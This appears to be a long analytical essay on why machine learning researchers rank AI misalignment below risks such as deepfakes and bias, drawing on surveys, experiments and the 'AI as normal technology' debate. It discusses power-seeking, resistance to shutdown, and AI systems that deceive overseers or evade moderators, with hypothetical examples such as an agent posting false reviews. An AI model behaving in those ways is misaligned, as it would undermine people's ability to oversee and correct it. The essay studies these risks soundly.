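It is harder to say how many machine learning researchers hold this view. Twenty-eight of Gates's interviewees discussed AI policy, and only four of them said people should work on near-term problems. The interviews took place a year before the open letter, when people talked far less about extinction and researchers had less to object to.

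#### When is a worry a distraction?

The charge of distraction depends on three claims: attention to AI is limited, talk of misaligned AI takes some of it from present harms, and this is a bad trade. The DAIR statement supports the third claim by calling the powerful minds in the letter "imaginary", since attention spent on an imaginary danger is wasted. But a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI won't accept that argument, even if its claims about exploited workers are all true.

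The distraction argument gives people who reject the agentic premises another reason not to prioritize a danger they already doubt. It could persuade people who accept those premises only if present harms were more important or much easier to reduce. They might say, for example, that a new law could protect gig workers next year, whereas nobody knows what law would keep a superhuman system under control.

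The claim about accountability doesn't depend on the premises in the same way, because a company could be fully to blame for building a system that pursues the wrong goals. Much of what the DAIR statement recommends, such as making companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their systems' output, would be useful against harm from either bias or misalignment. The two camps therefore have more in common on accountability than the tone of their dispute suggests.

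#### Testing the argument on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether people who hear about extinction lose interest in other harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with about 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. Some read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms to society or its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

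Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate ones. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophic risks. When Hoes announced the results, she called catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals would have favoured finding that the catastrophic headlines reduced concern about immediate harms.

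This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that frightening stories about the future push present problems out of people's minds. The sample was large, and because participants saw randomly assigned headlines, differences in concern between the groups should be due to the headlines rather than to the kind of person who reads such stories. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

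However, a few headlines in a brief experiment can't reproduce the years of news coverage, speeches and conferences that critics worry about. People's opinions about misinformation or job losses may also have been too settled for any headline about extinction to change.

A more serious limitation is that people can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another. A participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, just as an ESPAI respondent can rate all eleven scenarios "extreme". A funding agency, however, has a limited budget. Suppose it pays for ten projects on bias and then, after a year of headlines about extinction, moves two of the grants to alignment. Its staff may care about bias as much as before, but research on bias has lost a fifth of its money. If the government instead responds to the headlines by giving the agency four extra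 grants for alignment, research on bias loses nothing. An experiment on the public's concern would give the same result in both cases.

The same is true of policy. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on superintelligence can't spend it on automated border controls. But the committee might hold hearings on AI only because it fears superintelligence. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need records of grants, hearings and laws from before and after the rise in concern about extinction, and a way to estimate what would have happened without that rise.

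Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at campaign groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction probably takes little public attention away from other issues. But it could still change the priorities of officials and wealthy donors, whose decisions matter most to the critics.

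### Do these reasons explain the ranking?

Researchers may sincerely give one of these reasons even if it didn't cause their low concern. Gates presented an argument and asked for a reaction, which invites people to look for a flaw. Someone who had never thought about misalignment would probably find one within minutes, but that flaw couldn't explain why they hadn't worried about misalignment the day before. While 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. For many of those who hadn't heard of alignment, unfamiliarity may be a better explanation than any objection they raised.

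If objections to the argument about wrong goals kept people from giving misalignment priority, those who accepted the argument should have been keener to work on the problem. The interviews allow a rough test of this. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument had no interest in working on alignment, compared with 69% of those who rejected it. Gates tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, so those who were asked may have been unusually open to it, and the 69% figure may be too low.

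They gave mostly practical reasons for this. They had other interests and skills, didn't feel close enough to the relevant research, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. These reasons have little to do with whether misalignment is dangerous, but they might still affect how concerned researchers say they are, because people tend to know most about the problems near their own work.

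A researcher's field seems to matter too. In one breakdown, 57% of computer vision researchers never accepted the argument about wrong goals, compared with 18% of those working on subjects such as robustness, privacy and fairness. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the exact figures mean little. Computer vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety. They may have good technical grounds to doubt the argument, or it may be that nobody in their field talks about it.

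Social pressure could distort the answers in either direction. An academic who privately fears misaligned AI may mention disinformation instead to avoid ridicule from colleagues, while a sceptic at a company whose leaders discuss runaway AI may keep quiet. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity, which helps, but it doesn't stop people from unknowingly adopting the opinions of those around them.

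When Gates contacted interviewees again five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 12 had done anything new in their work as a result, and none of those 12 had expressed a possible interest in alignment research.

A better test would change one belief and measure whether concern changes too. For example, a survey could show a random half of its respondents a system that passes its safety tests and then misbehaves, before asking everyone to rate the same scenarios. If faith in testing keeps concern about wrong goals low, respondents who saw the failure should rate scenarios about wrong goals as more concerning than the other half does.

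## Do researchers reject the idea that AI systems will pursue their own goals?

Machine learning researchers may rank misalignment below other risks because they doubt that AI systems will have long-range goals, or that they will seek power to reach them. If either premise is false, a misaligned system is a faulty product, and people who use AI to do harm are the greater danger. If this explains the ranking, researchers who doubt either premise should rank misalignment low, and those who accept both should rank it high.

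Doubting one premise can greatly lower a researcher's estimate of the risk. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance that advanced systems will pursue goals over long periods, a 70% chance that some of those goals will then be seriously wrong, a 70% chance that such a system will seek power or resist correction, and a 50% chance that people will fail to stop it. The chance of losing control is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 22%. A colleague who lowers only the third estimate, to 25%, gets about 8%.

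The colleague's 8% would have been an ordinary answer to the 2023 ESPAI's questions about extinction. A researcher could give that answer without rejecting any of the premises, so it matters which ones researchers doubt and how strongly.

### What researchers expect of AI systems in 2043

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people judged each trait. "Unlikely" meant a probability of 10–40%, and "even chance" meant 40–60%.

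Most respondents expected some AI systems to be capable and unpredictable. Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The figures were 81.4% for talking like a human expert on most topics and 69.1% for frequently behaving in ways that surprise people. Of the eleven traits, only "Take actions to attain power" had a median below "even chance".

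At least half of the respondents therefore put the chance of power-seeking below 40%. Nearly all respondents judged both traits, so at least about 32% (82.3% + 50% − 100%) must have expected some AI systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals while doubting that any would try to gain power.

These two expectations are consistent. A chess program finds moves that its programmers never thought of, but it doesn't try to control its electricity supply. The sales agent that posts false reviews has found an unexpected way to achieve its goal. Someone could expect advanced AI to do this often without expecting the agent to open hundreds of accounts so that moderators can't stop it.

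The doubt about power-seeking is more striking because the question was broad. "Take actions to attain power" doesn't specify whose power, or whether anyone objects. It arguably covers a system that wins an election for a politician on the politician's orders, or one that buys up computing capacity for its owner. If some respondents read it that broadly, even fewer expected a system to seek power against people's wishes. The question also covered "at least some" systems, so a single example in 2043 would have been enough.

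However, respondents who answered "unlikely" did not rule a trait out, and a risk that is unlikely in this sense can still be too high to accept. Respondents were also rather unsure of their answers, since no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait. Some may have answered "unlikely" because the question asked about 2043, even if they expect power-seeking systems later, such as in 2060.

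### How researchers responded to Russell's argument

The respondents who read Stuart Russell's argument had more information than a short phrase would give, because the passage covered self-preservation as well as wrong objectives. AI Impacts reports the full range of answers to the three questions that followed.

| Question about the problem Russell describes | Above the middle answer | Middle answer | Below the middle answer |
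|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | 54% (very, or among the most important) | 32% (moderately) | 14% (not important, or not real) |
| How hard is it compared with other AI problems? | 57% (harder) | 30% (as hard) | 13% (easier) |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other AI problems? | 31% (more) | 39% (as valuable) | 30% (less) |

Only 5% of the 1,322 people who answered the first question said that the problem wasn't real. That is hard to reconcile with a field that rejects the agentic premises outright, since anyone who thought it absurd for a machine to want to preserve itself could easily have said so right after reading the claim.

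Researchers can agree that an argument "points at an important problem" without accepting all of it. A researcher who knows from experience that objectives are hard to specify may recognise that problem and pass over the sentence about self-preservation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, many programs collect the reward without doing the task. The answers about 2043 suggest that many researchers did agree selectively. They mostly accept that systems will pursue goals and that the goals may be wrong, but they are less sure that systems will seek power or resist correction.

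The low score for working on the problem today is weaker evidence of doubt than it looks. Since 54% thought the problem at least very important and only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than others, at least about 23% must have thought it very important but no more valuable to work on now. They could have had several reasons for this without disagreeing with Russell. If a problem is very hard, a year's work on it may achieve little. Because the question specified "today", some may have thought that later researchers, with more advanced systems to study, would do better. Respondents were also comparing it with "other problems in AI", which presumably included the one they had chosen to spend their careers on.

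In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 7.8% of the 103 researchers said it was not at all plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech. Such a risk could involve misuse, though, so the answers don't show how many respondents accepted the idea that AI systems will pursue their own goals.

### Do the doubters worry less?

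All of these results describe groups, but the explanation is about individuals, and the same averages could arise in two ways. Researchers who doubt that AI systems will seek power might put false information far above wrong goals, while those who expect power-seeking do the opposite. Or both kinds of researcher might put false information first by the same margin. The agentic premises would explain the ranking only in the first case.

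To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether respondents who thought power-seeking unlikely rated the wrong-goals scenarios lower, relative to the other scenarios, than those who thought it likely. Grace and colleagues report the trait answers and the concern ratings separately, so their results don't include this comparison. It would not take much work, because the anonymised answers are public and AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the survey in December 2024 with new charts and open-source code.

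The survey may also have enough data to test for a correlation between the two sets of answers. About 660 of the 2,778 participants judged the traits, and 1,345 rated the scenarios. If AI Impacts assigned the two sets of questions independently, about 320 people answered both (660 × 1,345 / 2,778), enough to distinguish a correlation of about 0.11 or more from chance (2/√320). If AI Impacts instead gave the two sets to separate groups, no reanalysis can test for a correlation, and a future survey would have to ask the same people both sets.

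### Tools and agents

The best available substitute is a much smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs, their knowledge of AI safety and their reasons for scepticism. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some personal contacts. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

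Field turned the most common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average ratings for the five statements most directly relevant to the agentic premises and to catastrophic risk.

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
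| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People with what he calls the "controllable tool" view expected AI to remain a tool, and tended to think that it could be turned off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned.

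This is the pattern to expect if doubts about agency lead to low concern. But Field inferred the two worldviews from correlations between statements, and correlations don't show that people fall into two camps. Height and weight are correlated, but people aren't all either tall and heavy or short and light. Most of Field's respondents could be somewhere in between. At least 20% must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (43% + 77% − 100%), a moderate position that doesn't fit either camp very well.

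It is also unclear whether researchers conclude that AI is safe because they think it has no goals, or already feel that AI is safe and agree with any statement that supports that feeling. "Catastrophic risks" also include engineered viruses and cyberattacks, so a researcher who thinks people overstate these risks may not be talking about misalignment.

Academics and safety researchers seem to disagree much less about whether AI will have goals than about whether people could stop it. They are only about half a point apart on whether future AIs will be mere tools, and about a third of a point apart on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. The gap is 1.6 points on whether we can always turn AI off, and 1.7 on whether people overstate the risks.

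Few safety researchers took part, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Every average for this group is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. With so few people, an average can easily be off by 0.8 points. The larger gaps are too big to be due to chance, but the group mostly came through one fellowship and may not be typical of other safety researchers.

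#### What the sceptics wrote

Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and published a selection of their answers. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from a rogue AI, when the real danger was structural harm that builds up slowly. This person mentioned fake news that undermines a common view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation.

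These two answers reflect the ESPAI's ranking, and neither respondent said whether AI systems could have wrong goals. The second could accept every premise about AI agents and still think that societies will be in serious trouble before any system can act on wrong goals.

Other respondents do deny that AI systems, or at least current ones, have agency. One argued that intelligence and autonomy are independent of each other and that large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This is a serious point, because a system can know a lot about chemistry without wanting to do anything with it. However, developers can add autonomy by giving a language model a task and running it in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and chooses the next step. The model needn't have any motivation before someone gives it the task, and Russell's argument is about what happens after that.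 Another respondent complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models.

One answer described the misconception as the belief that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Russell would agree that this is a misconception. He begins his passage by saying that the concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not consciousness. A researcher who rejects the film version therefore hasn't rejected Russell's argument, and may never have come across it.

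### Have researchers rejected the argument or never met it?

A low rating is an expert judgement if the researcher has studied instrumental convergence and found it unconvincing, but it isn't evidence against the argument if the researcher has never heard of it.

Many of Field's respondents knew little about the subject. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence (70% among academics). Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

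But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training data, though many of them have probably done this hundreds of times. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term for the standard argument that they will.

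In Field's data, researchers who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even if that link were entirely causal, other factors would have to explain almost all of the difference between worried and unworried researchers.

Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), only 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group was only about 20 to 25 people, and it probably included all seven safety researchers. None of those seven can have agreed, because their average rating was 1.29 and a single 4 would have made it higher. Without them, the 15% rises to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41% but represents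 only three or four people.

#### Does meeting the argument change anyone's mind?

If researchers are unconcerned because they haven't heard the argument, showing it to them should raise their concern. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. One was Russell's account of the alignment problem, and two were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

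Respondents rated the statements again after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts about catastrophe had no more effect than the *Wired* article. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but that conclusion may be too strong. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for studying a subject.

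The experiment and the ESPAI both count against the idea that one good article would bring unconcerned researchers to agree with the safety researchers. In the ESPAI, most of the people who read Russell's passage agreed that the problem was important, but reading it didn't persuade them as a group that alignment was more valuable to work on than other problems.

#### People who have thought about it more

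Researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction (a median of 9%, against 5%). This could mean that researchers become more worried as they learn more, in which case the field's low ranking of misalignment would partly reflect a lack of thought.

Selection could produce the same difference even if thinking never changed anyone's mind. Imagine 100 researchers who put the risk at 15% and another 100 who put it at 3%. Worried people are more likely to read about what worries them, so suppose 60 of the first group and 30 of the second think hard about the subject, and no one changes their estimate. The average among the 90 who thought hard is (60 × 15% + 30 × 3%) / 90, or 11%. Among the other 110 it is about 7%. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that thinking hard had raised the estimates by half.

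The people who have thought little about the argument are also a mixed group. Some have never heard it, while others heard it years ago and quickly dismissed it as nonsense. Both would honestly report having given it little thought, so asking people how much they have thought about it can't distinguish those who rejected it for a reason from those who don't know it.

The medians of 9% and 5% for extinction show a modest difference. They are safer figures than another set in Grace and colleagues' preprint, which seems to show a much stronger effect. In that set, 71% of people who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But elsewhere the preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The extinction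 medians don't have this inconsistency.

More experienced researchers are slightly less worried, as we would expect if technical expertise led people to reject the argument. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, compared with 51.4% of those with at least ten years in their field and 48.0% of those with at least twenty. But the share hardly varied with success, at least as measured by citations. It was 56.3% among researchers with more than 10,000 citations.

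Researchers with long careers in the field are somewhat less worried, which may be due to knowledge, age or memories of earlier predictions that failed. Even so, nearly half of those with twenty years' experience gave the worst outcomes at least a one-in-twenty chance.

### The case for treating AI as a tool

Survey answers on a scale from 1 to 5 don't include reasons, so they are a poor guide to how good the tool view is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make a much more careful case for it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades as people worked out how to use them. They think people should keep control of AI and can do so without a technical breakthrough.

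Their argument rests on a distinction between capability and power, and it doesn't require AI systems to lack goals. Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, authority or access to machinery, and people decide how much of these to give it. They can limit an AI agent's permissions, monitor what it does, require approval for important steps and install automatic cut-offs. Companies already use such measures to manage software and employees they don't fully trust.

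Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a system with dangerously wrong goals would fail long before it controlled anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it took the instruction literally. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. To get a consequential job, a system must first do well in many less consequential ones. They also regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, one that developers can help detect by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems.

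If they are right, people will stay in control of AI, and the harm it does will mostly depend on what people want from it and how societies adapt. The ESPAI's ranking then makes sense, because misuse, inequality and the concentration of power deserve more attention than a machine that escapes. A researcher who reasons this way has considered the argument about misalignment and rejected its conclusion.

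#### A reply to the tool view

The paperclip robot fails early because people can see what it is doing wrong, whereas Gates's AI chief executive leaves things out of its memos. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidate systems, 80 are safe, 15 have wrong goals that show up in trials, and five have wrong goals that don't. The trials remove the 15, which reduces the share of systems with wrong goals from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85). Repeating the same trials won't remove the remaining five, and their good record may earn them more authority.

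Defenders of the tool view can reply that people needn't rely on trials alone, since they can limit even a trusted system's permissions. This works as long as people want to keep those limits. An agent that waits for a manager's approval before each purchase is slower than one that doesn't, and a company with slower agents may lose business to its competitors. Permissions that look reckless today could be normal in ten years, even if nobody ever decides that AI should have power. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that carelessness also costs companies money, and that regulation can make it cost more. That is often true when the damage is quick and easy to trace to the company that caused it, but less reliably so when the damage comes years later or falls on other people.

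The two sides also disagree about whether mistakes are reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from failures, as they did with earlier technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects this learning to stop working with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its proponents believe that once someone activates such a system without having solved alignment, people can never regain control or change its goals. They also argue that most goals such a system might have would require abundant resources, including energy and computing infrastructure. On this view, people would be unable to apply what they learned from even a single failure.

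That conclusion assumes that the system can obtain resources people haven't chosen to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and ESPAI respondents expressed a similar doubt when they judged "Take actions to attain power". How much power an AI system could gain depends on the people around it as well as its intelligence. A brilliant prisoner may never escape a well-run prison, but may escape easily if the guards are overworked or if one of them will help him in return for investment advice. Machine learning researchers have no special expertise in how companies and governments will behave.

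The tool view can treat deception as an ordinary engineering problem only if people can see what a system is doing and why. Researchers have relevant expertise on whether people will be able to do this, but in 2023 they weren't very confident. Of the 912 people who answered a question about typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. For 2043, the median answer was an even chance that people could trust at least some systems to explain their actions accurately. These answers don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because developers can inspect a system more closely than its users can. But they do mean that many of the researchers who doubt that AI will seek power also doubt that users will be able to tell why it acts as it does.

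## Do researchers worry more about harms they have already seen?

When AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in October 2023, most of them had probably seen a deepfake, but none had seen an AI system with wrong goals cause a catastrophe. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily remember or picture one like it. This tendency alone could have led researchers to rank false information first and wrong goals lower, even if they accepted all the agentic premises.

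### How ease of recall affects judgement

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It is usually a good guide, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

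In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people judged the first position more likely for most of them, and the median guess for each letter was that it comes first twice as often. Words that start with K, such as "king", come to mind sooner than words with K in third place, such as "bake", because people search their memory by how words begin. Paying people for accurate answers in another version of the experiment made no difference.

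Nobody can check a judgment about AI catastrophes by counting, as they can with an answer about letters. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely, while a single compelling story can make it seem probable. For example, people may think an accidental nuclear war is more likely after watching a film about one. They also tend to consider only simple stories, because it is hard to imagine several things changing at once and affecting one another.

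Misalignment could be at a disadvantage because it takes longer to imagine. A deepfake does harm when somebody makes a false video and other people believe it. Misalignment causes a catastrophe only if developers give a system the wrong objective, their tests miss the problem, people give the system authority, and attempts to stop it fail. A researcher who spends ten seconds on the question may not think through all of these steps, and may rate the danger low without having found any of them implausible.

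### Dread can push the other way

Research on how people perceive danger gives a reason to expect researchers to worry less about harms they have already seen. *Rating the Risks*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, compared how experts and three groups of laypeople judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, rated nuclear power the riskiest. The experts rated it much less risky, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the laypeople did.

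The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The students' and League members' ratings didn't, but Slovic and his colleagues could predict them almost perfectly from how much people dreaded the activity, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately, and that the odds against it happening that year were about two million to one.

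Lay respondents described the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and catastrophic. They found familiar technologies such as X-rays and electric power less dreadful and less risky. A very powerful AI with the wrong goals could fairly be described in the same terms as nuclear power. If machine learning researchers judged AI as these laypeople judged nuclear power, unfamiliarity would increase their concern, and they would rank misalignment near the top.

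It is unclear whether machine learning researchers more closely resemble the experts or the laypeople in Slovic's study. They are experts on AI, but they have no equivalent of the statistics or technical estimates of annual deaths that Slovic's experts could rely on. Estimates of deaths would also leave out many of the harms in the ESPAI, such as a manipulated election. And most machine learning researchers are laypeople when it comes to epidemics and dictatorships.

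### Two counterexamples

Availability and dread make opposite predictions about four of the ESPAI's scenarios, which makes them useful for comparing the two explanations. The last column gives each scenario's place in a chart by Grace and colleagues, ordered from most to least concern.

| Scenario | Prediction from availability | Prediction from dread | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, e.g. deepfakes | High | Low | 1st of 11 |
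| Dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses | Low | High | 5th |
| Bias makes injustice worse, e.g. in hiring | High | Low | 6th |
| Badly set goals cause a catastrophe | Low | High | 7th |

If we count the top five as high, availability and dread each correctly predict two of the four results. Availability predicts the results for deepfakes and wrong goals, and dread predicts those for viruses and bias.

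Concern about engineered viruses is harder to explain by availability. No group is known to have used AI to make a virus that killed large numbers of people, but 73% of researchers were seriously concerned about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. That share ties for third place, although the scenario is fifth in the chart.

Availability can explain almost any ranking after the fact if any vivid memory counts. The researchers had just lived through a pandemic, which could have made the harm from an AI-designed virus easy to picture, but decades of films about murderous computers should have made AI with the wrong goals easy to picture too.

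Bias, by contrast, was among the best-documented harms of AI long before the survey. In 2018, for instance, news broke that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs. Machine learning researchers had more reason than most people to know about such failures, since their own conferences published papers on them. They still ranked bias below viruses, and it was far from the top of UCL's list of researchers' greatest worries.

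This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Bias was probably the sixth of the six scenarios that seriously concerned more than half of respondents in 2023, which would put the share concerned about it between 50% and 71%. So researchers did worry about bias, but less than its long record of harm would suggest.

Knowing a harm well can also make it seem smaller. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood control by Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst flood they had recently seen appeared to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Similarly, a researcher who has read twenty papers on biased hiring systems knows roughly how bad such systems usually are, and perhaps how to improve them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have also seen plenty of deepfakes and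 still rank false information first.

### Familiar wrongdoers

The ranking makes more sense if researchers worry more about harms done by familiar kinds of people. Everyone knows that propagandists, terrorists and dictators exist and roughly what they want, so it is easy to imagine AI making them more dangerous. Biased hiring systems and misalignment have no such familiar culprit, because a hiring system can be biased without anyone intending it, and misalignment involves a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. This explanation fits all four scenarios in the table.

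The rest of the list also fits the idea that researchers worry more when they can easily imagine people who want to do harm. Such people are easy to imagine in the four scenarios that seriously concerned the most respondents in 2023, which were false information, manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers. The scenarios ranked below them can all happen without a wrongdoer: inequality, bias, the two scenarios about wrong goals, people spending less time with one another, and, if nearly all work is automated, most people losing their economic power and people struggling to find meaning in life.

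This explanation should be treated with some caution because it was also fitted to the results after the fact. The scenario about public opinion describes AI systems doing the manipulating, which a reader could take to mean that the systems act on their own. Inequality was also nearly tied with dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers. And the presence of wrongdoers can't explain the order of the other seven scenarios. Familiarity explains that order better, since researchers ranked inequality and bias above an economy with almost no human workers.

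Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests how familiar wrongdoers could affect judgement. They played people a recording of word pairs, some closely related, such as "knife" and "fork", and others unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". Sixty-eight listeners then judged whether they had heard each pair two or three times. They thought the related pairs had come up more often, although both kinds were equally frequent. "Terrorist" and "virus" are also closely related, as are "dictator" and "surveillance". A survey question that joins such words may seem to describe something that happens, even if the respondent can't name a case involving AI. However, remembering a word list is very different from assessing a threat.

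A simple experiment could test this. Half of the respondents would rate a scenario in which criminals use an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers. The other half would rate a scenario in which an agent shuts them down while trying to complete a task for the hospital. Both versions would give the same number of deaths and the same probability. If the first version still drew more concern, researchers would be responding to the criminals rather than to the amount of harm they expect.

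### Do vivid events change researchers' minds?

If ease of recall strongly affected researchers' answers, those answers should change after a year in which one of the dangers is constantly in the news. The ESPAI covers two such periods.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, including one about extinction. By October 2023, researchers must have found it much easier to picture an AI catastrophe than a year earlier. But Grace and colleagues report that the average probability researchers gave to HLMI turning out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These drops are too large to be chance. Adding venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain them either, since it made little difference to the opinions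 reported.

The other period is 2024, when many countries held elections and the news media constantly warned about deepfakes. Concern about false information was 86% before those elections and 83% in December, after most of them. It had little room to rise, but concern about the manipulation of public opinion started lower and didn't rise either.

Researchers may discount stories that they think are wrong. In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Someone who thinks this probably won't become more worried after reading a headline. The public may be easier to influence. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, whereas Field's texts had no clear effect on his much smaller group of experts.

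These results are evidence against the idea that researchers simply worry about whatever is in the news. But researchers may still respond to actual events, which are different from warnings such as a letter about extinction or a claim that deepfakes could swing an election.

### How much harm is on record?

Researchers' ranking of the dangers doesn't closely match how much harm each had done, though the record of that harm is patchy. Past harm may therefore not explain the ranking, although it would have been a sensible basis for one.

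False information is the top concern in the ESPAI, yet its measured effects on elections have been modest. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for treating AI as a normal technology, examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that about half involved no attempt to deceive anyone. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 27 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British, French and European Parliament elections that year. It found no clear evidence that they had changed a result. Such counts miss what people share privately and can't measure a gradual loss of trust in genuine videos.

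The evidence that AI could manipulate opinion in future is stronger. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone could use this ability to run a dishonest campaign on a huge scale, but the study measured persuasion in experiments, so it is evidence of what AI can do rather than of harm it has done.

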